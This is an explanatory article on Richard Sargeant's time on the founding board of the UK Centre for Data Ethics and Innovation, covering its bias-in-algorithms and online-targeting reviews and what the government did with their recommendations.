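# Richard Sargeant on the founding board of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

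## The Centre, its first board and Sargeant's appointment

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a public body that advised the UK government on the laws, standards and oversight governing how organisations use data about people and artificial intelligence (AI). The government set it up in 2018 within the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and gave it a part-time board of outside experts. One of them was Richard Sargeant, then chief commercial officer of ASI Data Science, a London AI company that renamed itself Faculty in February 2019. He served for about four years, longer than most of the founding members, and ministers changed the board's purpose during that time.

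Sargeant clearly sat on the Centre's first board, but it is harder to tell how much of the Centre's work was his own, because the board made its decisions together and published few of its members' remarks.

### Why the government created the Centre

DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) traced the idea for the Centre to reports by the Royal Statistical Society, the Commons Science and Technology Committee, and the British Academy and Royal Society jointly, and to a promise on data ethics in the 2017 Conservative manifesto. The Chancellor committed money in the Autumn Budget that November, promising a "world-first advisory body" in a passage that CSER, a Cambridge research centre, quoted on its website. The May government's Industrial Strategy, published the same month, named AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges". The AI Sector Deal of April 2018 combined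 just under £1 billion of public, business and university money for the industry. In it, the government presented the Centre as a companion to the spending, with the Deal helping AI spread and the Centre advising on using data ethically.

DCMS opened a twelve-week consultation in June 2018, at about the time it named Roger Taylor, founder of the healthcare data company Dr Foster, as chair. The Royal Society (2018) welcomed both steps on 18 June. In the consultation paper, the department described algorithms that could learn enough about people to influence what they bought or read, automated decisions that rejected job applicants without a clear explanation, and a few large companies with more data than a newcomer could match. DCMS did not think the law was failing, because Parliament had just passed a new Data Protection Act and regulators already covered the sectors where most of these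 systems were in use. But it thought nobody in the country had the permanent job of identifying gaps in the existing rules.

More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. The government published its response on 20 November 2018, and the final terms of reference are in that document, DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). They gave the Centre three functions:

- finding gaps in governance, by reviewing existing regulation, commissioning research and watching for new technology;
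- setting out best practice, for instance by working with industry bodies on standards and codes of conduct, or by assessing ways to share data;
- advising the government on changes to policy and regulation, and giving regulators expert help.

DCMS called its changes to the June draft limited, and most were, but it removed a line that would have had the Centre set high-level ethical principles. It also replaced an expectation that the Centre would report regularly to Parliament with an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament. In return, the government committed to answering substantive recommendations within six months, rather than responding once a year as it had first proposed.

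The Centre could not make or enforce rules. DCMS had ruled that out from the start because it thought any new regulatory power should probably go to existing regulators. Lord Ashton of Hyde, the DCMS minister in the Lords, told peers on 21 November that, as far as he knew, the Centre also had no specific powers to demand information (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018). It therefore needed the owner's cooperation to examine an algorithm.

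Ministers remained responsible for policy. The Secretary of State had to agree the Centre's yearly work programme, DCMS civil servants staffed the Centre, and its budget of £9 million over three years came through the department. Ministers described these arrangements as interim and intended to establish the Centre and its powers later through an Act of Parliament. The government had also chosen the Centre's first two subjects, bias in algorithmic decisions and the use of data to shape what people see online. It announced them in the 2018 Budget, before Sargeant and his colleagues began their term on the board.

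Respondents to the consultation disagreed over issues that bear directly on appointments like his. Some businesses complained that the plans put too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities, campaign groups and academics worried that a body with close links to industry might not be able to challenge unethical practice. DCMS replied that ethics and innovation supported each other, though it accepted that the Centre should be "mindful of potential conflicts of interest". It then appointed a board that included several people who worked for companies in the field.

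### The board of November 2018

Jeremy Wright, by then Secretary of State, announced the members on the day the consultation response was published. According to the UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*, DCMS had run a fair and open competition over the summer, and the appointments were for two years from 26 November 2018. Lord Stevenson, who had applied unsuccessfully, questioned Ashton in the Lords the day after the announcement. Ashton told him the only possible reason for his rejection was that his front-bench duties left him no time, since the department expected two to three days' work a month.

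Wright appointed eleven people to sit on the board with Taylor. Sargeant, Edwina Dunn and Kriti Sharma came from business. Dunn had founded the customer-data company Dunnhumby and now ran Starcount, and Sharma led AI work at the software company Sage. Adrian Weller was a machine learning researcher at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Luciano Floridi was professor of the philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford, and Susan Liautaud taught public policy at Stanford and had founded the Ethics Incubator. Dame Patricia Hodgson had chaired the communications regulator Ofcom, and Dame Glenys Stacey, the chief inspector of probation, had headed the exams regulator Ofqual. Baroness Rock and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, had both sat on the House of Lords committee on AI. The last member was Lord Winston, the fertility scientist.

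The board's membership was close to what the department had advertised for. Computer Weekly's *Jeremy Wright announces Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation board* reported that DCMS had wanted lawyers, philosophers, data scientists, religious leaders and economists. The board included a philosopher and a bishop, but the announcement described nobody as a lawyer or an economist.

The announcement described each member in a line or two and did not explain why they were chosen. Sargeant's entry listed only his job at ASI Data Science and his role as co-founder of Engineers Without Borders UK, a charity he helped start as a student. His earlier career probably explains his appointment better. He had worked at the Treasury and in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, which did long-range policy work for Downing Street. He then moved to Google, where he was UK head of public policy, according to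 *Richard Sargeant*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). He later returned to government, working at the Home Office and at the Government Digital Service, the team responsible for putting public services online. At ASI he advised organisations in a range of sectors on how to use AI.

Sargeant had made policy, represented a large technology company to policymakers, worked on the government's digital services, and then joined a firm that organisations paid to bring AI into their work. This experience was useful to the Centre, which had to persuade departments and companies because it could not compel them. His employer also stood to gain or lose from how the government treated AI. The same was true of Sharma and Dunn, who held senior posts at technology and data companies.

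### Attendance and length of service

CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* for 10 December 2018 record that Sargeant attended the board's first meeting, which lasted four hours and was held at the offices of techUK, the technology industry's trade body. The CDEI's minutes for 2019 show that he also attended on 31 January, 6 March, 12 June, 18 July and 12 September, when the board met in Edinburgh. He missed the meeting of 17 April 2019. He attended again on 23 January 2020 and, after the board had moved its meetings online, on 24 September 2020.

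The two-year term ran out in November 2020, but Sargeant joined the remote meeting of 27 January 2021, so DCMS must have extended or renewed his appointment. Every other founding member except Stacey also attended that day, so he was not singled out. The CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Agenda* for 20 May 2021 suggests that staff expected him at that meeting too, but an agenda is weaker evidence than minutes.

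On 10 September 2021, the data minister John Whittingdale announced in a written statement (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021) that the Centre would now concentrate on putting the government's data and AI policy into practice, with help from a refreshed advisory board. Most of the founding members left, but Rock, Weller and Sargeant stayed, as did Dunn, who became interim chair. *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (CDEI, 2021) listed Sargeant, misspelt as "Richard Sergeant", among the Centre's technical specialists rather than its industry leaders. The technical label fits him loosely, as he had studied social and political sciences and made his career in policy, government and commercial management.

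Sargeant stayed on in a smaller role. Under the new terms of reference, CDEI's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), members advised on projects and used their contacts to help the staff, but were not responsible for the budget or final sign-off on publications. They sat in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers. The CDEI put their pay in October 2021 at £10,800 a year for up to three days a month, or £300 a day for anyone who worked all three.

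Sargeant attended the refreshed board's first meeting on 27 October 2021, sent apologies on 25 January 2022, and attended on 26 April and 25 October 2022. He had left by the meeting of 7 March 2023, whose minutes list him under neither attendees nor apologies. He is also absent from the minutes of the last meeting, on 5 September 2023, four days before the board closed.

So he left at some point between late October 2022 and early March 2023. The CDEI's register of members' interests, updated on 22 November 2022, omits Sargeant, but it also omits Dunn, Rock and Weller, who had all attended in October. Dunn was still winding up her service two months later, when she wrote in *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (Dunn, 2023) on 24 January that her time with the Centre was "coming to a close". The register may show that all four founders' terms were ending at about the same time, since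 four years from the original appointments fell on 26 November 2022, but neither document establishes exactly when any of them left.

The other document, CDEI's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, is a page of members' biographies dated 25 April 2022. It omits Sargeant, although he attended a meeting the next day. The text must be later than its date, because it lists Neil Lawrence as interim chair, a post he took over when Dunn left.

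### What the minutes can show

The founding board agreed its working rules at its first meeting, and those rules explain why the minutes contain so little about individual members. Two thirds of the members made a quorum, and a simple majority of the quorum could carry a decision. On a board of twelve, that meant eight members present and five in favour. All members were then expected to support the decision, and anyone who wanted to disagree publicly in another capacity had to tell the chair or the secretariat beforehand. The board kept its papers closed so that staff could give candid advice. Staff made an audio recording of the meeting to help them write the minutes, on the understanding that they would destroy it afterwards.

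The published minutes are good evidence of who attended, who took on which task and what the board decided, but not of what individual members thought, because most contributions are attributed to "the Board" or recorded as points that came up in discussion. In January 2019, for example, the board decided that six months was too long for the government to take to reply, and asked staff to see whether DCMS would accept three. Sargeant was at the meeting, and may have raised the point, agreed with it or said nothing. The minutes attribute only one remark at that meeting to him, a courtesy in which he and Sharma, as members of the steering group for the bias review, congratulated the team on its work so far.

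The later minutes are no more helpful. In October 2022 the members split into two groups, one to discuss ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy and the other to discuss responsible access to data. The minutes do not record who was in each group, so they do not show even which discussion Sargeant joined.

On 17 April 2019 the board discussed how the bias review should define fairness, and whether fairness should cover social and economic status as well as the characteristics that equality law protects. Sargeant and Sharma, the two main members of the steering group, were away, so Sargeant made none of the board's points about the review in that meeting.

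## Bias in algorithmic decisions: the review Sargeant helped to oversee

Sargeant's clearest individual assignment on the board was the review of algorithmic bias. He and Kriti Sharma formed its steering group, with Adrian Weller as a secondary member. According to the CDEI minutes of 31 January 2019, the group was to meet in early February and then every six weeks. If it kept to that plan, it would have met nine or ten times before the pandemic disrupted the Centre's work in March 2020.

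The group oversaw the staff's work but did not control the project. According to the CDEI minutes of 6 March 2019, the board agreed that steering groups would have no formal power over spending. The full board also had to approve whatever the Centre published.

### The review's progress through the board

At the January meeting, staff told the board that they wanted to find where bias could enter algorithmic decisions and give organisations a clear process for detecting and reducing it. Members suggested looking at how public bodies and banks buy these tools, and asked whether to add healthcare to the sectors under study. They also asked how the Centre would get access to the relevant data and algorithms. Staff were relying on partnerships with organisations in each sector for this access. The final recommendations covered procurement, but healthcare did not become one of the sectors.

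On 12 June 2019 the board discussed how complicated policing was and asked staff to balance the review's breadth with depth, according to the CDEI. According to CDEI minutes, the board approved the interim report on 18 July for publication the next day, and in September it heard about the first paper on police data analytics by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank.

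Staff brought their main recommendations to the board on 23 January 2020, at a meeting Sharma did not attend. According to the CDEI minutes, members asked for practical steps the government could take, and for a wider and more positive framework than bias alone. They also discussed transparency and the standards people should expect of the public sector.

She and Sargeant missed the meeting of 19 March 2020, where the board discussed the review's tone, findings and recommendations and postponed publication because of Covid-19. Of the three, only Weller attended. The CDEI planned to get the board's final approval by correspondence, so Sargeant could still have commented on the text, but board minutes would not show it.

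By 24 September the board wanted to publish the review as soon as possible. Members agreed that the preface should come from the board as a whole, and that freedom from bias was not enough to make a technology fair (CDEI minutes). On 26 November, the day before publication, staff mentioned Weller's part in the communications plan. The CDEI minutes of that meeting do not mention a part for Sargeant or Sharma.

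### What the Centre meant by bias

In statistics, bias is a systematic skew in results. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) used the word more narrowly, for a skew that is also unfair. Some unfair bias is unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers characteristics such as sex, race and disability. But an algorithm could also be unfair by marking people down for their accent or education, which the Act does not list.

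Historical data is the most familiar source of bias. If a company has mostly hired men, a model trained on its past employees may learn to favour men. Uneven data collection causes a different error, because a model is less accurate for people who seldom appear in its data, as developers of facial recognition discovered. Design choices can also cause bias. The Centre gave the example of an algorithm that minimised the cost of getting people to engage with job advertisements. It showed the advertisements more often to men, without being told to, because reaching women cost more.

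People can bring bias back when they interpret an algorithm's output. Feedback can then make the bias worse. If police patrol wherever past arrests were most common, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will become training data for the next version of the model.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also revisited a case from 1988, when the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination because its program for choosing interviewees was biased against women and applicants with non-European names. The developers had designed the program to match the decisions of the school's admissions staff, which it did with 90–95% accuracy, so it reproduced their bias. The school still admitted a higher proportion of non-European students than most other London medical schools, and the Centre thought that probably nobody would have proved the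 staff's bias without the program.

Deleting sex or race from the data, which the technical literature calls "fairness through unawareness", often fails to prevent bias because other information can stand in for what the developer removed. Postcode correlates with race, and length of service can correlate with sex because more women take career breaks. If past recruiters favoured men, a model trained to reproduce their choices will give weight to anything that helps distinguish men from women, even if the data has no column for sex.

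Deleting gender from the data also makes the bias harder to detect, since an employer cannot compare results for men and women without knowing each applicant's gender. The Centre cited a complaint that Goldman Sachs, which managed the Apple Card, had given a man a credit limit 20 times his wife's. Goldman replied that it did not consider gender and so could not discriminate by it, but a model can produce different results for men and women without using gender.

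Several organisations told the Centre that data protection law stopped them from collecting the information they needed for such checks. The Centre said they were wrong. The law allows organisations to process sensitive data to monitor equality, although they cannot use that exemption to make decisions about individuals.

### A hiring example

Measuring the results doesn't settle which results would be fair. For example, imagine that an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Fifty applicants in A and 30 in B are qualified. The employer has 80 places and can tell exactly which applicants are qualified. It considers two ways of filling the places.

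| | Choose exactly the qualified | Choose 40 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate in A and B | 50% and 30% | 40% and 40% |
| Qualified applicants chosen from A | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Qualified applicants chosen from B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants chosen from A | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants chosen from B | 0 of 70 | 10 of 70 |

*Demographic parity* requires the same selection rate in each group. The employer can achieve this by choosing 40 people from each group, but would then reject ten qualified people in A and accept ten unqualified people in B. *Equal opportunity* requires qualified people to have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. The employer can achieve this by choosing every qualified applicant and no one else. Under the equal split, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance in A and a 100% chance in B.

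The two definitions are not enough, even together. Suppose the employer drew 40 names from each group by lottery. Selection rates would be equal, and every qualified applicant would have the same 40% chance, yet few people would call this a good way to hire.

The equal split also carries a legal risk. If A and B are men and women, the employer has rejected ten qualified men because of their sex to accept ten unqualified women. That is likely to be direct discrimination, which UK law generally forbids even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation warned that developers could create the same risk by using a protected characteristic to reweight a model or set different pass marks. It thought resampling the training data to represent groups properly was likely to be acceptable. The Equality Act also permits some "positive action", such as encouraging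 more people from a disadvantaged group to apply.

Many recruitment tools developed in the US apply the "four-fifths rule", a rough American test for discrimination that checks whether each group's selection rate is at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. An employer that chose exactly the qualified applicants would fail the test, because 30% is only three-fifths of 50%. The rule is not part of UK law, and an employer that changed its choices to pass the test could break UK law.

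The example depends on the employer knowing who is qualified, which real employers seldom do. Suppose the figure of 30 came from old performance ratings, and biased managers had wrongly marked down ten capable people in B. B would then have 40 qualified members, and choosing "exactly the qualified" by the old ratings would exclude ten of them. The Centre similarly said that a fairer model may look less accurate only because it no longer reproduces past decisions.

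### What Faculty's technical study compared

The Centre contracted Faculty, Sargeant's employer, to compare technical methods of reducing bias. Faculty sorted the many mathematical definitions of fairness by whether they compare groups or individuals, and by whether they rely only on observed results or on what would have happened if a person's circumstances had been different.

Faculty judged four of the group measures that rely on observed results to be the most practical for developers:

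- demographic parity, as in the hiring example;
- conditional demographic parity, which allows for differences that people accept as legitimate, such as age in car insurance;
- equalised odds, which requires equal opportunity for the qualified and also an equal chance that an unqualified person gets through;
- calibration, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group.

Developers have reason to start with these measures because they are relatively easy to compute, but that does not make them right for a given decision. The Centre used COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to show how the measures can conflict. A given COMPAS score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, so the system was calibrated. But the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice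 as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high risk score. Where one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, a calibrated system will place more of that group in the high-risk categories, including more people who will never reoffend. Better engineering cannot remove that conflict, and none of the measures shows whether police were more likely to arrest one group.

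The study also grouped the remedies by when a developer applies them. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the model or its training objective, which can preserve more of the model's performance but often means retraining it. Post-processing adjusts the model's scores or decisions afterwards. It works with most kinds of model, but it corrects the results without fixing the cause of the bias. It can also conflict with data protection law because it often uses protected characteristics to alter decisions about individuals. The Centre found that companies in finance put most of their effort into pre-processing, mainly by choosing variables carefully.

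Faculty was more optimistic about the results than its client, the Centre. In *The CDEI algorithmic bias report is a significant step forward* (2020), Faculty argued that practitioners often ignored ethical principles because nobody showed them how to follow them, and that its work supplied technical standards they could use. The Centre wrote that developers still lacked practical guidance on choosing, deploying and monitoring these methods, and that the law on some of them was unclear. Faculty had catalogued the options and shown what each involved, but a bank or council would still have to decide which kind of fairness it wanted.

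### The evidence from four sectors

The review covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The Centre chose them because organisations there made important decisions about large numbers of people, had a history of bias and were increasingly interested in algorithms. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh led a survey of the literature. Staff issued an open call for evidence, interviewed finance and recruitment companies, and met regulators and campaign groups. They also commissioned policing research from RUSI, opinion polls from Deltapoll and an online experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, which studies how people make decisions.

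Recruiters were the most advanced in collecting data on protected characteristics. Most of the software companies the Centre interviewed tested their tools for bias, but only some had the results checked independently. One company elsewhere had found that its model treated the name "Jared" as a key sign of a successful applicant.

Banks had used statistics in lending for decades, and most still preferred fairly simple models for credit scores because they could explain them to customers. But many held little data on customers' protected characteristics, so the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could not establish how much algorithmic bias there was in British finance.

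In policing, 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using or developing software to predict where crime would happen. The Centre reported no current evidence that British police algorithms were racially biased, but this is weak reassurance because the Centre also said that researchers still needed to measure the bias in police data. Home Office figures showed that officers were 9.7 times more likely to stop and search Black people than white people, and a model could learn from the records of those searches. RUSI's interviewees worried that forces had no official national guidance on using algorithms.

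Some councils had held off adopting tools that identify people at risk because they lacked the resources to follow up every case. Staff also feared being blamed if they ignored a warning and the case later went wrong.

The polls found that 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms to support decisions about them, and 19% of those people objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm doing so. After the August 2020 controversy over the statistical adjustment of school exam grades, awareness rose to 62% and opposition to 23%, a smaller change than the headlines might have suggested. But people were answering on the assumption that the algorithm was fair and accurate, which critics of the exam grades disputed, so their answers are little guide to trust in real systems.

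In the experiment, participants could move money away from banks that used algorithms in loan decisions. On average they moved twice as much when they learned that the algorithm used social media data or proxies for protected characteristics. Women seemed to punish the use of a proxy for sex more than men did, though the Centre described that difference only as "directional". Some participants accepted a proxy if it made the decision more accurate. The Centre warned that such questions were hard to frame neutrally. Still, the experiment shows that people object to particular kinds of data even when they tolerate algorithms in general.

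The Centre said the evidence was unclear on whether algorithms were more or less biased than the people they replaced. It argued for action because organisations could test an algorithm more systematically than they could test a human decision-maker, provided they collected the data and were willing to check it for bias.

### The recommendations and what followed

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation made 17 formal recommendations to the government and regulators, many of them for guidance. It wanted the Equality and Human Rights Commission to explain how equality law applied to recruitment algorithms, the Home Office to settle who was responsible for police data analytics, and the government to help councils buy and build tools lawfully. It also wanted clear advice on collecting data on protected characteristics and on which forms of bias mitigation were legal. It said the government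 should consider amending the Equality Act if that guidance left organisations too little room to correct bias.

Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, was among those who had called for a new regulator for algorithms. The Centre disagreed, because an algorithm is usually one part of a decision that a sector's own regulator already oversees. This argument is reasonable for banking, which has a strong regulator, but weaker for policing, where the Centre had found that no single body had the power or resources to take charge. The Centre also admitted that some regulators lacked the necessary skills, and that a system based on individual complaints may fail people who do not know that an algorithm has affected them. Ministers nevertheless left the job to existing regulators in their AI white paper of March 2023.

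The Centre had some legal support for relying on existing law, which already required public bodies, at least, to do some of the testing it wanted. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled that South Wales Police broke its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check its live facial recognition software for bias. The court did not need proof that the software was biased.

The review's most ambitious proposal, Recommendation 16, was a mandatory transparency duty for every public sector organisation whose algorithms had a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. Each organisation would have to publish how it decided to use the algorithm, what type of algorithm it was, how the algorithm fitted into the wider decision, and what the organisation had done to treat people fairly. The Centre wanted the duty to be compulsory because a department that published alone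 would attract criticism that more secretive departments avoided. In the next recommendation, the Centre asked the government to put minimum standards on transparency and fairness testing into its model contracts with suppliers.

The government adopted the transparency idea in a weaker form. In November 2021 the Cabinet Office published what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools and explain why they use them. The Centre had helped to develop it. The standard was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would make it mandatory for government departments. This requirement was administrative rather than statutory, and it did not yet bind the councils and police forces whose decisions the review had examined.

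## Online targeting: the review led by other board members

Sargeant took part in the Centre's other founding review, on online targeting, only as a member of the full board. The CDEI minutes of 31 January 2019 list Edwina Dunn, Dame Patricia Hodgson, Dame Glenys Stacey and Adrian Weller as its steering group. Weller was the only person on both reviews' groups.

Sargeant attended the January meeting, where members repeated that they wanted to keep political campaigning in scope. They thought the Centre was unusually well placed to examine it. He was absent on 17 April, when the board asked staff to cover democracy and elections more clearly. According to the CDEI, members were concerned that campaigns might not know what their rivals were telling voters.

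Sargeant was back on 12 June, when the board discussed how to balance better information and controls for users against measures aimed at the organisations doing the targeting. According to the CDEI minutes, members also wanted staff to work out how far they could rely on data protection law. He attended the 18 July meeting, where the board approved the interim report, and heard early results from the public research in September. On 12 December, staff told him and the other members how they planned to publicise the final report. None of these minutes records a remark by him about targeting.

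### What the Centre meant by online targeting

Online targeting is the use of data about people to decide what content, products or advertising each of them sees online. Advertisers had always aimed at particular groups, for instance by posting leaflets to wealthier postcodes. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation argued in its terms of reference, *Review of online targeting* (2019), that the internet had changed the practice by letting companies target individuals cheaply and on a huge scale, watch how they responded and adjust in real time.

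The final report, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Online targeting* (2020), concentrated on personalised advertising, in which someone pays to reach people with chosen characteristics, and content recommendation, in which a platform chooses which of the posts, videos or products it hosts to show each user. It mentioned personalised pricing only in passing, as a subject for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. In personalised pricing, a seller uses data about customers to charge them different prices for the same thing.

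Much personalised advertising works by auction. When someone opens a web page, the publisher offers the advertising space to many companies at once and sends them information about the visitor, often gathered through cookies. Each company decides what that person's attention is worth, and the highest bidder's advertisement appears. On Facebook, an advertiser could also upload a list of its customers and ask to reach the 1% of users who most resembled those customers. The advertiser would not know which shared traits Facebook had used to find those users.

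### How a recommendation system ranks content

A recommendation system needs a record of each user's behaviour, such as what they watch, like and share, and a description of the content. Some systems break a video or post into features and give each feature a numerical value, so that they can calculate which items are similar.

The system then looks for patterns. *Content-based filtering* recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen, while *collaborative filtering* recommends items that similar users liked. Many platforms combine the two. In the Centre's example, a video site finds that people who watch a recipe for Thai red curry often move on to one for Thai green curry. The system makes this link from viewing behaviour alone, so it would also link curry recipes to funny cat videos if enough viewers went from one to the other.

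From these patterns the system predicts how the user will respond to each item, and it puts the items in order. The order depends on what the platform has told it to maximise. Imagine that a site has made these predictions for someone who has just watched the red curry video:

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai green curry recipe | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
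| Alarming video about food poisoning | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Funny cats | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |

A site that maximises clicks will put the alarming video at the top, while one that maximises viewing time will multiply the second column by the third and put the recipe first. Neither calculation measures whether a video is accurate or good for the viewer, so a long conspiracy film could score very well on viewing time.

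The viewer's response then becomes new data, and the cycle starts again. Platforms can add rules to this process. Facebook, for example, tried to identify posts with sensational health claims and show them lower in people's feeds. Recommendations have a large effect on what people see. By YouTube's own figures, they accounted for 70% of views.

### Autonomy, vulnerable users and public debate

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation worried that systems trained on clicks would serve people's impulses rather than their considered preferences. It cited experiments in which people were 40% more likely to click on advertisements matched to their personality, and 50% more likely to buy. These are relative increases, and since few people click on any given advertisement, the absolute effect may be small. The Centre also cited research in which the order of search results shifted the preferences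 of undecided voters by 20% or more. That research shows that a biased ranking could influence voters, but it does not show that Google's ranking was biased.

The risks are greater for people who are already vulnerable, because a system can exploit a weakness without anyone intending it to. Someone who lingers over posts about self-harm may receive more of them. The Centre described the case of Molly Russell, who died by suicide in 2017 aged 14 and whose father blamed material she had seen on social media. In September 2022, after the Centre had published its report, the coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death and that algorithms had supplied some of it without her asking. Advertisers can also target vulnerable people deliberately, as anti-vaccine groups did with new mothers on Facebook.

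The evidence on public debate was weaker. The Centre cited a finding that false news stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, but people do the retweeting, so the finding does not isolate the effect of the ranking. It acknowledged conflicting research on whether "filter bubbles" exist, and said it was unclear whether targeting or human psychology drove the spread of polarised content. Its argument about political advertising did not depend on settling this. If only a campaign's likely supporters see a claim, opponents and journalists have little chance to challenge it.

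The companies held most of the data that could settle these disputes. The Centre treated this as a reason to regulate for transparency first and proposed no specific restrictions on targeting.

### What people valued and what worried them

The polling company Ipsos MORI carried out the public research and reported it in *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020). It held workshops with 147 people in seven places across the UK in June and July 2019, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI review of online targeting*. It then surveyed about 2,200 adults in two waves, in December 2019 and January 2020. The researchers also held sessions with young people, people in financial difficulty and people with mental health problems.

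Most workshop participants liked targeting. It helped them find relevant things quickly, introduced them to things they would not have looked for and put them in touch with like-minded people. When the organisers asked them to design an online service, most included some personalisation. They grew more worried as they learned how much data companies used, and even those who considered themselves "data savvy" said they were shocked. Many struggled to find and change their privacy settings, and some failed.

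In the survey, people's answers depended heavily on who was doing the targeting and why:

- 82% thought it acceptable for the NHS to target people who should have a flu jab, but only 19% thought it acceptable for a gambling company to target likely gamblers;
- 68% accepted music recommendations and 54% accepted personalised advertisements;
- 36% believed they had meaningful control over targeting;
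- 61% wanted an independent regulator to oversee it, while 17% preferred self-regulation.

Computer Weekly reported that 29% trusted platforms to target them responsibly. *UK AI watchdog reckons social media firms should be more transparent* (2020), an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, remarked sceptically that the Centre would naturally find support for regulation, and that the trust figures leaned only moderately towards distrust. The suspicion is partly fair, since the Centre had commissioned the research. But the majority for a regulator was large, and the workshops did not simply push people towards stricter rules. Participants initially wanted to ban extreme or unreliable content, but mostly changed their minds after discussing who would decide what to ban. They preferred that platforms make such content less prominent.

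### Regulatory oversight

In April 2019, ten months before the review ended, the government had proposed a regulator for online harms in a white paper. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wanted this regulator to oversee targeting through a code of practice. Platforms would have to assess the risks of their systems, record how they had weighed them, and disclose what share of views came from recommendations. The regulator would be able to demand information and send in outside experts to test a platform's answers.

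One objection was that a regulator of rankings could end up regulating lawful speech. The Centre discussed a 2018 German law that gave large platforms 24 hours to remove plainly illegal posts after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Critics feared that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe. The Centre therefore proposed regulating companies' processes rather than individual posts, and giving the regulator a legal duty to protect free expression and privacy. This reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide which risks a platform should have reduced. A platform can also effectively silence a lawful post by ranking it so low that hardly anyone sees it.

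The UK government's response was due within six months, but it was published as *Appendix B* (2021) on 5 July 2021, 17 months after the report. By then ministers had published a draft Online Safety Bill and chosen Ofcom as the regulator. The draft required companies to consider how their algorithms might spread illegal or harmful content, and let Ofcom commission reports from outside experts. Ministers said the Bill addressed many of the Centre's recommendations, but they claimed only that the Centre's evidence had informed policy that officials were developing in parallel.

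The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It kept the duty to consider algorithms when assessing the risks from illegal content and to children. Under Ofcom's children's codes, in force since July 2025, risky services are expected to filter harmful content out of children's feeds, which goes further than the review did. For adults, the Act is weaker than the 2021 draft. Ministers dropped the planned duties on lawful but harmful content in November 2022, after complaints about free speech. They provided instead for the largest services to give adults tools to avoid some of it.

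### Researchers' access to platform data

In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics studying elections, through a partnership called Social Science One. It then withheld essential data, citing privacy concerns that the researchers disputed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concluded that voluntary schemes were not enough, and recommended giving the regulator the power to make platforms provide independent researchers with secure access to their data.

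Privacy was the main difficulty. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data from an app built by a Cambridge academic. Under the Centre's model, an independent expert body would judge each application, and approved academics would work in a secure setting on data stripped of identifying details. Platforms could appeal, and researchers who misused data might face legal penalties. But limiting access to people at recognised academic institutions would exclude journalists and campaign groups. One such group, the American Civil Liberties Union, had brought the discrimination case over job, housing and credit advertisements that Facebook settled in 2019.

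Ministers did not accept the recommendation in 2021. They committed only to having Ofcom report on how much access researchers had and how to improve it, and the 2023 Act followed that approach. One option in Ofcom's report, published in July 2025, was an independent intermediary to manage access, much like the body the Centre had proposed.

Parliament had by then gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. This is close to the power the Centre wanted, although it belongs to ministers rather than the regulator. The Act itself gives researchers no right to data, and leaves the regulations to set who can apply, what they can see and how the scheme is enforced.

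### Advertising archives and user control

The Centre also wanted platforms to keep public archives of three kinds of advertisement: political ones, those for jobs, credit and housing, and those for age-restricted products such as alcohol. A political entry would show who paid, how much they spent, whom they meant to reach and who saw the advertisement. For the other two kinds, the Centre left out the intended audience because advertisers might regard it as a commercial secret. It also limited the data on who saw job advertisements to characteristics that platforms routinely collected, such as age and sex, so that platforms would have no reason to start guessing people's race. Such an archive could reveal that a job advertisement was shown mostly to men, but probably not that it was shown mostly to white people.

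The UK government welcomed the advertising archives that some platforms had set up voluntarily, but did not propose to make them compulsory. Against the Centre's advice, it left advertising out of the draft Bill and referred the subject to a separate programme. The final Act gave the largest services duties on fraudulent advertising, but did not require archives. The Elections Act 2022 requires digital campaign material to show who is behind it. The Centre had wanted such labels to also tell voters that they had been targeted.

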